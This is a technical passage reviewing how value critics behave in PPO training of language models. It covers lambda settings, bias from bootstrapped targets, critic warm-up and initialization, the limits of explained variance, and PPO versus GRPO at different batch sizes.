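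The policy's advantages still contained predictions. *VAPO* adapts the policy lambda to the length L of each response:

policy lambda = 1 − 1/(αL)

With α set to 0.05, the TD error containing the final score had a weight of about two billionths in the first token's advantage. The advantages of early tokens therefore depended almost entirely on the critic, whose initial error could reach the policy before training on the correct targets removed it.

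*VAPO* attributes the weaker performance of the version without separate lambdas to decay of the reward signal as it travels back through the response. This explanation implies that the version's critic lambda was below 1, but the paper does not give the value. Experiments that change only the critic's target, covered in the next section, are better evidence on this point.

Starting the critic as a copy of the reward model had done less harm in earlier RLHF work. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found similar results whether the critic was copied from the reward model or the fine-tuned language model, although pretraining the critic made training more stable. In the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), the reward-model copy had larger losses than the language-model copy for the first few rounds but smaller ones after about 20, and the policy earned higher rewards.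 That system normally trained the critic alone for 50 rounds before updating the policy.

Response length may explain part of the difference. Huang and colleagues' summaries had at most 53 tokens. At λ = 0.95, the TD error containing the final score still has a weight of 7% at the first token of a 53-token summary. In the earlier chain calculation, a correction at this λ moves back about 20 tokens per round, so it would cross such a summary in about three rounds. It would need about 400 rounds to cross a response of 8,000 tokens.

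### Whether any value function will do

To justify separate lambdas, Yuan and colleagues argued that using an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy's updates. They wrote the advantage as the λ-return minus the current prediction, then dropped the current prediction because it is only a baseline. That step is correct, but they overlooked the later predictions that the λ-return includes when λ is below 1.

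Suppose two possible tokens are equally good, but the critic overrates every state that follows the second by 0.4. With λ = 0.95 and 100 tokens still to write, the second token's estimated advantage is about 0.4 higher than the first's. More data does not remove this bias if the critic stays the same.

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* had already explained that only λ = 1 guarantees unbiased updates with any critic. Using separate lambdas for the policy and the critic doesn't itself introduce bias, since a critic with exact values gives unbiased advantages at any policy lambda. But an inaccurate critic can still bias the advantages when the policy lambda is below 1.

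*SeeUPO* (2026) limits the bias of a GAE advantage to the critic's largest error times

(1 + γ − 2γλ) / (1 − γλ)

For γ below 1, this factor falls towards 1 as λ approaches 1. At γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, it equals 2 for every λ below 1. The worst case is therefore no better at λ = 0.99 than at λ = 0.9 when responses can be arbitrarily long. A higher λ does help in a short response. With 100 tokens still to write, the TD error that includes the final score has a weight of 37% at λ = 0.99 and almost zero at λ = 0.9.

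Even so, policy lambdas of 0.95 and 0.99 gave much better results than 1 in the VC-PPO experiments. With a pretrained critic, the reduction in noise apparently outweighed the bias.

### How the policy changes the critic's data

Critic errors can persist even when the critic trains only on actual scores, because a biased critic changes the policy, which changes the text the critic learns from.

Overestimates tend to correct themselves in this loop because the policy tries the responses that the critic overrates. When the critic underrates a kind of response, the policy produces it less often, so the critic gets fewer examples that could correct its estimate. If long reasoning falls from 50% to 1% of responses, for example, the critic gets one fiftieth as many examples of it. The critic may then predict the scores of short answers accurately while still underrating long reasoning.

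This could explain why the collapsed runs did not recover. Late in training, the plain PPO model in *VAPO* still answered without reasoning first. The experiment did not measure how much of this came from the critic and how much from the policy having lost the habit of reasoning.

Value pretraining removes the initial error only for the policy that generated the pretraining data. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that, for a model with 35 billion parameters, only 5.0% of the initial policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 policy updates. A critic trained on the initial policy's responses will correctly rate very long responses as likely failures, but that estimate becomes far too low as the policy improves.

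In August 2026, *Le Critique* suggested that pretraining on responses from several policies might help a critic adapt. Shen and colleagues tested this in October. They pretrained one critic on responses from policies of different strengths and another only on responses from the initial policy. The first critic predicted scores better early in training, and the policy trained with it learned faster and performed better after the same number of updates. The second critic gradually caught up in accuracy. The two datasets also differed in size, so the variety of policies may not explain the whole benefit.

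Shen and colleagues also made the critic learn faster than the policy, by giving it a learning rate five times as high and training it on each batch twice instead of once. They used the same length-adaptive formula as *VAPO*, but with α = 1.5, which gives the TD error that includes the final score a weight of about 51% at the first token. In a long response, this setting exposes the policy much less to the critic's mistakes.

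### Critics with a new output layer

A system that checks answers automatically may have no reward model from which to initialize the critic. In *Le Critique*, the critic starts as a copy of the language model with a new, randomly initialized output layer. This avoids a reward model's bias against unfinished text, but the critic's first predictions are arbitrary.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, showed how poor such predictions can be. They trained a model with 122 billion parameters to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal and tracked the critic's explained variance:

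1 − variance of (return − prediction) / variance of return

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for a critic that predicts the same number everywhere. In a run without warm-up, the critic's explained variance started at −33.6 and was negative in 30 of 58 recorded steps. In another run, the critic had first trained for one pass over about 15,000 tasks. Its explained variance was never negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The two runs also had different tasks and rewards, so the warm-up may not explain the entire difference.

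Improving the critic did not always improve the policy. In preliminary runs with a smaller model, Yang and colleagues raised the critic's learning rate from 10 times the policy's to 20 times. The critic's explained variance rose from −39 to 0.11, but the reward stayed flat. Their main run used a policy lambda of 1. If the smaller runs did too, the critic served only as a baseline, and its errors added noise but no bias to the policy gradient.

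Beechey, Yuen and colleagues reported more serious damage in *Darwin Mobile Agent* (June 2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to operate phone apps in eight tasks, with returns between 0 and 1. When the critic had a random output layer and no warm-up, the policy collapsed immediately. They explained that random weights can produce predictions outside the 0-to-1 range, which lead to wrong advantages.

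Beechey and colleagues found that a warm-up that trained only the critic prevented the collapse. To their surprise, so did initialising the output layer with a bias of 0.1 and no random variation. The policy could then train from the first step and learned faster than with a warm-up. The calculation of neighbouring errors suggests that this works because the critic cannot favour one token over another until it has learned from real outcomes. If it predicts 0.1 everywhere and γ = 1, every TD error except the last is zero. Beechey and colleagues still recommended also using a warm-up, in case the chosen bias is far from the true values.

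Shen and colleagues likewise found that smaller random weights in the output layer reduced the critic's early loss from 0.72 to 0.45. By the end of pretraining, the two losses were nearly equal, at 0.24 and 0.21.

*EVPO* (2026) tested more directly whether the critic's early predictions harm training. On two puzzle games, Sokoban and FrozenLake, one version of PPO trained the critic as usual but ignored its predictions for the first 50 or 25 steps, using the batch's average return as the baseline instead. Another version first trained the critic alone for 200 steps. Both improved on ordinary PPO. The first version gave the critic no extra training, so its gain suggests that the early predictions were hurting ordinary PPO.

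In the tool-using system of *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), the critic and the policy share most of their weights, so the critic's first random updates also damage the policy directly. Without a warm-up, accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, was about 9 points lower.

Some systems do not need a critic warm-up. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from one in a test on 1,460 problems that the model could already solve. That test began with a policy lambda of 1, at which the critic's initial error cannot bias the average direction of the policy's updates. They still warmed up the critic for 15 rounds in their larger experiments.

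### Episodes that stop early in agent training

Agents that operate a phone or computer often need many steps, and training sometimes has to stop an episode before its natural end. In theory, the target should then include the critic's prediction of the reward still to come, since treating the cutoff as a real ending wrongly counts that reward as zero.

When a crash or another outside cause interrupted an episode, Beechey and colleagues got better results by setting the future value to zero, even though that value was false, than by using the critic's prediction. The version with zero learned faster and reached a higher final success rate. They concluded that a predictable underestimate may be safer than an unreliable prediction.

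The sizes of the two errors help explain this. If the agent had a 20% chance of success when the episode stopped, a value of zero is too low by 0.2. A target that uses the critic contains the critic's full error, which can be much larger early in training. The comparison could change as the agent improves, because at a 90% chance of success a value of zero is too low by 0.9. Using zero also penalises long episodes, which have more opportunities to crash. The experiment covered only eight tasks, which the researchers had chosen because the agent initially succeeded at a moderate rate.

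Their system avoids most cuts by training only on finished episodes and keeping unfinished ones for a later round, which makes the data somewhat older than the current policy. This did not noticeably harm learning. Runs with 8, 16 and 32 phones reached about the same success rate, although more phones meant older data.

Other systems accept a bias against long responses. Yang and colleagues started more trials than they needed, trained on the first 512 to finish and discarded the slowest. The critic therefore trained on too few of the longest trials. Huang and colleagues described a simpler rule for summaries that gives a fixed score of −1 to any response that reaches the length limit without an end token.

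A sufficiently accurate critic can make such rules unnecessary. *Unlocking the Critic* (September 2026) took a critic from an ordinary PPO run on maths problems, froze it and calibrated its predictions. The critic judged truncated responses about as accurately as complete ones. Training that used only the critic's predictions, converted to pass or fail, as the reward matched PPO with real answer labels at a limit of 5,120 tokens.

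## Critics trained on their own predictions in language-model training

Bootstrapped targets can make language-model training less stable. The most direct evidence comes from Qi and colleagues, who changed only the critic's target and kept the rest of the training method the same. They compared whole training runs, so their results show the harm but not how any single error spread.

### The controlled study

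The study trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve. A sound method should bring the reward on such a small and easy set close to 100%. If it fails, the fault lies in the method and not in the model's ability. Each run lasted 1,500 iterations of 1,024 responses, and the researchers also tracked accuracy on the 2025 AIME, which was not part of the training set. They changed one component at a time and kept each change in the steps that followed:

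| Method | Policy lambda | Critic lambda | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | Rises, then collapses |
| DPPO | 1 | 1 | Stable |
| DPPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | Unstable |
| DPPO with bounded predictions | 0.99 | 0.99 | Approaches 100% |
| DPPO with bounded predictions | 0.99 | 1 | Steadier, and converges faster |

The run in the first row collapsed even though it used no bootstrapping. PPO limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, so it allows much smaller absolute changes for rare tokens than for common ones. With a limit of 20%, PPO stops rewarding a rise in a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 but still rewards one from 0.80 to 0.95. DPPO limits the change in the probability itself, and this was enough to stabilise training at λ = 1.

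Lowering λ to 0.99 made training unstable again. Qi and colleagues kept this setting as a stress test because it lets the critic's errors bias the policy's updates. The change lowered λ for both the policy's advantages and the critic's target, so the result can't show which of the two caused the instability.

The last two rows separate these causes because the policy λ stays at 0.99 and only the critic's target changes, from a mixture of rewards and predictions to the final reward alone. Both the training reward and the AIME accuracy became steadier with the new target. The paper calls the run with bounded predictions stable compared with the unbounded run, but unstable compared with the run in the last row, so the gain from the new target is one of degree. The comparison also covers only one small model and one value of λ below 1.

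### Why the critic looked accurate

With the bootstrapped target, the critic's explained variance quickly approached 1 while the policy was still unstable. Qi and colleagues had calculated it against the critic's training target instead of the actual return:

explained variance = 1 − variance of (target − prediction) / variance of target

At λ = 0.99, that target consists mostly of the critic's previous predictions. In a 5,000-token response, the final reward has an average weight of about 2%. Most of the remaining weight falls on predictions for the next few hundred tokens, which usually resemble the current prediction because the prefixes are almost the same. The critic therefore starts each round close to its target, whether or not it predicts the outcome correctly.

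A critic can even have its predictions backwards and still score well. In this illustration, which is not a published result, responses to one prompt always score 0 and responses to another always score 1. The critic predicts 0.9 at every token for the first prompt and 0.1 at every token for the second. With γ = 1 and D tokens still to write, the target is

(1 − λᴰ⁻¹) × prediction + λᴰ⁻¹ × final score

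For responses of 10,000 tokens, the critic's explained variance before any further training is:

| Critic lambda | Explained variance against the target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9995 |
| 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.999 | 0.68 |
| 1 | −2.24 |

The predictions are the same in every row. Only at λ = 1 does the measure compare them with what actually happened.

When Qi and colleagues switched the critic's target to the final reward, they also measured explained variance against that reward, and the figures became plausible. A developer who keeps a bootstrapped target can still measure explained variance this way, since the final rewards are available.

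Even against real scores, explained variance needs careful reading. *EVPO* breaks it down as

(variance of true values − variance of critic errors) / (variance of true values + variance due to luck)

where luck means the spread of scores around the true value. The measure is positive when the critic is a better baseline than a constant, but luck keeps even a perfect critic below 1. If half the prompts have a 70% chance of success and the other half 30%, a critic that knows these chances exactly has an explained variance of only 0.16 at the start of a response. A value close to 1 at that point would be a reason for suspicion.

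Explained variance also ignores any constant error, because adding the same amount to every prediction doesn't change the variance of the differences. If the true values are 0 and 1 in equal numbers, and outcomes match them exactly, a critic that predicts 0.3 and 1.3 gets a perfect score of 1. R² is a similar measure that does count such offsets, according to scikit-learn's reference page *sklearn.metrics.explained variance score*. This critic's R² is 0.64.

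A positive explained variance doesn't guarantee good policy training. In a reasoning run in *Li²SAO* (2026), the explained variance of a critic without pretraining was about −3.0 when policy updates began at step 10. It reached zero by step 30 and rose from about 0.1 to 0.4 between steps 50 and 200. The policy's training accuracy still fell behind GRPO's after about step 50, when the critic was already predicting better than a constant would.

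### Keeping predictions within the possible range

In the stress test, a critic with an ordinary linear output predicted values outside the range of 0 to 1, although every response scored either 0 or 1. Qi and colleagues prevented this by passing the output z through a scaled arctangent:

V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) × [½ + arctan(z)/π]

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest possible rewards, and no finite z gives a prediction equal to either. For rewards between 0 and 1, z = 0 gives a prediction of 0.5 and z = 10 gives about 0.97.

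Because the bound applies directly to the predictions, it limits the error that can enter both the critic's next target and the policy's advantages. No prediction can be wrong by more than the width of the reward range, so errors cannot grow without limit as they did in the earlier two-state example. Errors within the range are still possible, as with the critic whose predictions are backwards but never leave the range.

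A critic can make impossible predictions even when its errors don't compound, since a linear output can also overshoot for simpler reasons. In a larger test with about 40,300 problems, the critic trained on real scores instead of bootstrapped targets, and removing the bound on its output still slowed learning and lowered AIME accuracy.

Rescaling the estimated advantages to unit variance magnifies a critic's errors most late in training, when the policy solves nearly every problem. The true advantages are then close to zero, so much of what the critic estimates is error. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.02, rescaling makes them 50 times as large. Without this step, Qi and colleagues reached a similar training reward and better AIME accuracy in the small test. The benefit in the larger test was modest.

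### Adjusting λ to the length of the response

With the policy lambda fixed at 0.99, the TD error containing the final reward has a weight of 0.7% at the first token of a 500-token response and practically zero at the first token of a 5,000-token response.

*VAPO* reduces this difference with a length-adaptive formula, λ = 1 − 1/(αL), where L is the response length and α is a constant. The weights in GAE add up to about 1/(1 − λ), which is roughly the number of later tokens that the advantage estimate covers. The formula sets this sum to αL, a fixed share of the response length.

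*VAPO* sets α to 0.05, so the advantage estimate covers about the next 5% of the response. This is equivalent to a fixed λ of 0.95 for a 400-token response, but λ rises to 0.9975 for an 8,000-token one. Removing only the length adjustment lowered the AIME 2024 score from 60% to 45%.

With the length-adjusted lambda, the weight of the final TD error at the first token is about e^(−1/α), whatever the response length. Wei and colleagues give this weight, the smallest for any token, as 0.0045% for α = 0.1 and 14% for α = 0.5. Qi and colleagues used α = 0.4, which gives about 8%. In their small test, a fixed policy lambda of 0.99 raised the training reward fastest, but AIME accuracy peaked early and then declined. A policy lambda of 1 avoided the decline but learned more slowly. The length-adjusted lambda learned faster than λ = 1 and had a smaller decline than λ = 0.99.

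All of these runs used a critic lambda of 1, so the formula limits how far the critic's errors reach into the policy's advantages but does not change the critic's target. A bootstrapped critic would still learn from its own predictions under the same formula.

### Critics that fit their targets better

A critic that trains on real scores can still predict them badly. *Start Classifying* (August 2026) changes the critic's output layer and loss. The critic outputs probabilities for 101 narrow bins between −0.1 and 1.1 instead of a single number. Its target is a small bell curve centred on the real score, and it trains with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. PPO uses the probability-weighted average of the bins as the value estimate.

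For a maths model with 7 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on five competition sets from 15.9% to 18.7%. Classification alone doesn't explain the gain, because training with a critic that had only two classes, success and failure, gave 15.5%, and training with one that put the whole target in a single bin gave 14.9%.

The researchers also compared predictions with success rates over 256 fresh continuations of each unfinished response. The standard critic was too optimistic about responses that were likely to fail. Among those with a success rate below 50%, its Brier score, which is based on squared error, was 0.296, compared with 0.121 for the new critic. If a response has a true value of 0.2 and the critic predicts 0.6, a success gets an advantage of 0.4 instead of 0.8, and a failure gets −0.6 instead of −0.2.

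*Start Classifying* also presents similar-sized average advantages for correct and wrong responses as a sign of a good critic. With the new critic, these averages were about +0.46 for correct responses and −0.47 for wrong ones, compared with +0.23 and −0.60 for the standard critic. But an accurate critic produces equal sizes only if half the responses succeed, so the comparison with fresh continuations is the stronger evidence. Both lambdas were 1 in these experiments, so the critic served only as a baseline.

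In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argued that predicting a value in a single step may be too hard for a language model. They trained standard critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the scores of one fixed policy, using ten random seeds for each size. Larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied sharply between seeds.

An alternative from April 2026 is a generative critic, which writes out its reasoning about an unfinished solution and then scores it from 0 to 10. Its reward increases as the score gets closer to the actual result. Its accuracy improved with model size. On problems like those in training, its mean squared error was 0.0531, compared with 0.0666 for a standard critic. On AIME 2024, it was 0.0249, compared with 0.0524.

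Despite its general ability, GPT-5 had an error of 0.129 when prompted without special training, compared with 0.051 for the trained critic, which had 8 billion parameters. Shan and colleagues attribute GPT-5's larger error to having too little information about the policy it was judging.

The policy trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9% on six maths benchmarks, while three VC-PPO runs with a standard pretrained critic averaged 50.9%. Each training iteration with the generative critic used about 2.1 times as much compute as one with ordinary PPO.

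Both critics learned from real scores, so neither method tests what happens when errors pass through bootstrapped targets. A more accurate critic would put smaller errors into such targets, but the targets would still contain its predictions.

### Failures that remain with real scores

A training run can stop improving even when the critic is trained on real scores. Qi and colleagues compared their full method with a critic-based baseline that used real scores and the length-adjusted policy lambda. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the baseline's AIME accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 steps. The full method, which also bounded the critic's predictions and did not rescale advantages, kept improving.

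*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on programming, mathematics and web search, and found more severe failures. Ordinary PPO, *VAPO* and the categorical critic each collapsed on at least one task, although PPO ran with λ = 1 throughout. On the programming task, the categorical critic's explained variance approached 1 only after its policy had collapsed, presumably because a failed policy's scores are easy to predict.

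Zhou and colleagues point mainly to noise in the scores. Some prompts produce nearly identical scores every time, while others produce widely different ones. The prompts with more varied scores dominate the critic's updates even when the critic's predictions are right on average. Zhou and colleagues therefore weighted each prompt in inverse proportion to the standard deviation of its scores. They also trained the critic on smaller batches, which limits the effect of extreme cases. On the programming task, none of three runs collapsed with the full method, while two of three collapsed without these two changes.

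The choice of training data can also create a feedback loop. Some systems discard responses that reach the length limit. A critic trained only on the remaining responses learns the average score of finished responses, and the policy loses its incentive to finish. For example, longer reasoning might raise accuracy among finished responses from 60% to 80% while the share that finish falls from 90% to 50%. Overall accuracy then drops from 54% to 40%, but the critic's training data doesn't show the drop because the unfinished responses were discarded. In one experiment, nearly all responses eventually hit the limit. Keeping the unfinished responses in the critic's training data reduced the problem.

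Critics trained on real scores also tend to predict nearly the same value throughout a response. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, compared a critic with the success rates of repeated continuations from points within each response. The success rates often changed sharply from one step to the next while the predictions barely moved. Part of their explanation is that every token in a response has the same target, so the loss for one response separates into two terms:

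average squared error = (average prediction − score)² + variance of the predictions

The second term penalises any change in the prediction during the response. Over enough responses, the correct values still minimise the total loss, because responses that begin the same way end in different scores. The flatness must therefore also depend on limited data, limited capacity or incomplete training.

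Li and colleagues trained the critic at only three widely separated points in each response, which lowered its error by 36% at a point 30% of the way through, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%. Predictions that barely change over a response would be especially misleading with a bootstrapped target, because each one would closely match those after it and make the critic's explained variance look high.

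### How to follow one error through training

None of these studies introduced a known error into a critic's starting predictions and measured how much of it remained after each round. Qi and colleagues' result could come from initial errors that faded slowly, new errors that arose during training, or predictions that lagged behind an improving policy, all of which bootstrapping can worsen.

Other experiments come close. Beechey and colleagues compared random and constant starting predictions, but they did not control the size of the starting error, and they reported the policy's success rate, which does not show how the error changed during training. *EVPO* added a known amount of random noise to the outputs of a fully trained critic. The policy got worse as the noise increased, and training collapsed completely at a standard deviation of 10, when typical values were around 0.5. This shows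 that critic errors can cause damage, but it does not test an error that the critic has learned and might pass on to itself, because the noise was fresh and added to the outputs.

A more direct experiment could use Qi and colleagues' small set of problems. It would start with a frozen policy and a linear-output critic already trained on real scores. Researchers would copy the critic and add 0.2 to all of the copy's predictions. Both critics would then train on the same responses in the same order, each computing targets from its own predictions. The gap between their predictions on unseen responses would show how much of the added error remained, because most errors they share would cancel out. Repeating this with critic lambdas of 0, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1 would show the effect of bootstrapping.

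Theory gives two predictions to test. For responses of 5,000 tokens and λ = 0.99, the earlier fading formula implies that the error at the first token would stay almost unchanged for dozens of rounds and then fall quickly, reaching half its size after about 50. That calculation assumes that the critic fits each round's targets exactly and learns every prefix separately. At the other extreme, training might change only a single offset shared by all prefixes. Averaged over the response, the correction would then be

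1 / [L(1 − λ)]

times as strong as at λ = 1, which is one fiftieth. The slowdown is similar in both cases, but the shared offset would start to shrink in the first round. The shape of the curve would show which description fits a real critic better.

Another version would plant the error only in responses to geometry problems, and only after the model had begun to check its answer. If the error then appeared in predictions for earlier tokens, and was stronger at low λ than at λ = 1, bootstrapping would be the likely cause. The comparison with λ = 1 is necessary because shared parameters can spread an error without bootstrapping.

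The researchers can measure the gap between the two critics without knowing the true values. To check accuracy as well, they could sample repeated continuations, as Li and colleagues did. With 256 continuations and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 0.03. With 16, it is about 0.13, so the estimates are useful only when averaged over many prefixes. Explained variance would not detect the uniform error of 0.2 because it ignores constant offsets.

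The last stage would train the policy too, with every combination of 0.99 and 1 for the policy lambda and the critic lambda. Each combination would need several pairs of runs with and without the planted error, as well as pairs without it that differ only in their random seeds, to distinguish the error's effect from ordinary variation between runs. If the planted error soon disappeared at every critic lambda but the bootstrapped runs still became unstable, the cause would have to be errors that arise later. If the planted error lasted longer at a critic lambda of 0.99 and the policy went wrong only in the runs that contained it, the initial error would be the cause.

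## When bootstrapping is worth the bias it brings

A single outcome is weak evidence about the choices that led to it. If a response has a 50% chance of success from some point on, its score will be either 0 or 1, and training needs many scores to distinguish a good token from a lucky one. Bootstrapping replaces part of that noise with a prediction that averages over earlier experience, which may be why VC-PPO did better with a policy lambda of 0.99 than with 1. Whether the reduction in noise is worth the added bias depends on how accurate the critic is and how much data each update has.

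### Where TD learning saves data

*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) explains how bootstrapping uses data more efficiently with the example of a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page. Each visitor gets one version at random, may click through to a shared checkout page, and may then buy. Monte Carlo learning estimates a version's value as the share of its own visitors who bought. TD learning multiplies the version's click rate by the purchase rate at checkout, which it estimates from the visitors to all 100 versions.

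Suppose that 10% of visitors click, 5% of those buy, and each version has 1,000 visitors, so the true value of every version is 0.5%. Monte Carlo learning has a typical error of about 0.22 percentage points because it has only about five sales per version. TD learning has a typical error of about 0.05 percentage points because it estimates the purchase rate from about 500 sales.

Cheikhi and Russo proved a general version of this for values stored in a table. As the data grow, the mean squared error of TD at a state s, divided by that of Monte Carlo, approaches

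C(s) = weighted average over states s′ of (visits to s′ that come after s) / (all visits to s′)

The average covers s itself and the states that can follow it. A state has more weight if episodes from s visit it often and if its next step is very uncertain. In the shop, the fraction is 1 for the web page and 1/100 for the checkout page, where most of the uncertainty lies. C is then about 0.055, so TD needs roughly one eighteenth of the data for the same accuracy. C is at most 1, and it equals 1 when no other episodes lead to the same later states.

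Bootstrapping can reduce error more for advantages, which the policy trains on, than for state values. If two actions lead to the same later state, an error in that state's value raises or lowers both actions' estimates equally and cancels in the difference. In a simulated process with five states per step, TD's mean squared error for a state's value was about a fifth of Monte Carlo's at 120 steps. For the difference between two states' values, it was as little as a hundredth. Monte Carlo's error for that difference grew in proportion to the length of the process, while TD's stayed constant.

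This assumes that the checkout page has the same value for every visitor. If one version attracts people who buy 10% of the time, TD uses the shared rate of about 5% and estimates that version at half its true value.

### Why text offers less to share

In text generation, the state is everything written so far, so two responses that have diverged never reach the same state again. Any response that reaches a given prefix has already passed through every earlier one, so all the fractions in the formula are 1 and tabular TD would save nothing. Cheikhi and Russo similarly point out that, in the shop example, TD would behave like Monte Carlo learning if the checkout state also recorded which page the visitor had come from.

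Any saving for text must therefore come from a network that treats similar prefixes alike, which a network also does when trained on Monte Carlo targets. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) trained agents to move boxes on a grid and tested them on pairs of start and goal that never occurred together in training. Agents trained on Monte Carlo targets could also combine pieces of experience to handle these new pairs. Agents trained with TD did slightly better, but network size made a much larger difference.

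How much bootstrapping saves in general is still an open problem, according to Chen and Maguluri. Their methods give upper bounds on the error for each λ, but a smaller upper bound does not prove that a method is better without matching lower bounds.

### Bias and noise in the policy's updates

For the policy, the question is how well an update points in the right direction. Let g be the true policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the expected reward fastest. Training estimates g from a batch of B responses. Wei and colleagues describe each method of estimation with two numbers:

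- The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between the method's average estimate and g. It is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
- The noise scale ν is the variance of the estimate from one response, divided by the squared length of the average estimate.

Averaging over a batch leaves the average estimate unchanged and reduces the noise. Relative to the squared length of the average estimate, the remaining noise has a squared length of ν/B. A typical batch estimate is therefore √(1 + ν/B) times as long as the average one, but its component along g is the same on average. This gives the approximation

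expected cosine with g ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

Wei and colleagues compare only the directions of gradients because common optimisers largely ignore their lengths. For example, GRPO's group average includes the response's own score. With groups of G responses, this multiplies the average gradient by 1 − 1/G without changing its direction, so c is still 1 if GRPO does not also divide by the standard deviation.

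Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic usually lowers both ν and c. A larger batch reduces the effect of ν, but it cannot raise the cosine above c. Suppose that PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000:

| Batch size | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for B gives the crossover:

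B = (0.8² × 1,000 − 1² × 100) / (1² − 0.8²) = 540 / 0.36 = 1,500

With 100 responses, PPO's update is as accurate as GRPO's would be with about 470. Lighter bootstrapping raises the batch size at which GRPO becomes as accurate as PPO. If PPO had c = 0.95 and ν = 300, that batch size would be about 6,200.

Longer tasks can make gradient estimates noisier. Wei and colleagues show that when the only reward is a final score between 0 and 1, the variance of a simple Monte Carlo gradient estimate grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 in episodes of 5 steps to 4,032 in episodes of 200.

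They tested the approximation on the same robot, where they could simulate about two million episodes to compute an almost exact g. They estimated c and ν from batches of 65,536 episodes and used them to predict the cosine at smaller batch sizes, with a median error of 0.003. PPO's alignment was always lower than GRPO's, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. They did not repeat this test of c and ν on language models.

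### PPO against GRPO at different batch sizes

The study by Wei and colleagues covers more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. In the language-model runs, a model with 3 billion parameters learned to solve maths problems and one with 4 billion learned to complete tasks in a Linux terminal. PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective but computed advantages differently. PPO used the length-adjusted policy lambda, with α = 0.1 for heavy bootstrapping and 0.5 or 1.5 for lighter.

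These are the average test scores in per cent:

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Maths | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Maths | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
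| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In maths, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 2.7 points at the smallest batch size and 1.9 at the next. In the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes. These leads disappeared as batches grew, and PPO with heavy bootstrapping (α = 0.1) lost its lead first. It was still ahead at a batch size of 64 but two points behind at 1,024, where the versions with lighter bootstrapping were level with GRPO. The maths scores average three training runs, but each terminal score comes from one.

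In the simulated control tasks, the batch size at which GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO also grew with episode length, and over a wider range. In Pendulum, where the policy swings up a pole and balances it, that batch size was 4 for episodes of 5 steps, 256 for 25 steps and 65,536 for 200 steps.

All the critics in this study trained on Monte Carlo targets, so the results measure the bias that a critic's predictions pass to the policy but don't cover critics that learn from their own predictions. A bootstrapped critic could have larger errors, which would lower c further, and no batch size would make up for that.

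The comparison with GRPO also changes two things at once, adding a critic and bootstrapping from it. In the control tasks, Wei and colleagues separated the two by running PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline. Its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were within 0.004 of those for α = 1.5 at every batch size. They did not run λ = 1 with language models. At the two smallest batch sizes in the maths tasks, α = 0.5 scored 1.5 and 0.9 points higher than α = 1.5, but neither gap reaches two standard errors. PPO's lead at small batch sizes is good evidence for having a critic but weaker evidence for bootstrapping from it.

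### What the critic costs

A critic takes extra computing time, so runs with equal batch sizes can differ in total compute. In the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and a batch of 128 scored about as well as GRPO with a batch of 512. Wei and colleagues estimate that the PPO run took 91 hours on an H100 GPU and the GRPO run 342. The PPO figure leaves out about 50 hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. Even with all of that pretraining added, this PPO run would have used well under half the GPU time of the GRPO run.

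With a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO's scores and used 18–29% less compute. A critic is therefore worth using when collecting responses takes a lot of compute. In the terminal tasks, generating responses took about 80% of GRPO's processor time, not counting the computers on which the agents ran their commands.

### Critics that receive hidden information

A more accurate critic reduces noise without any bootstrapping. One way to make the critic more accurate is to give it information that the policy does not have, such as the correct answer to a maths problem, or the other responses to the same prompt and their scores. *Le Critique* calls such a critic a privileged value function.

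Giving the critic extra information adds no bias at λ = 1 if that information is independent of the next token, given the text so far. The correct answer meets this condition because it is the same whichever token the policy picks. The response's own final score does not meet it, and a critic that received that score could predict it perfectly. Every advantage would then be zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

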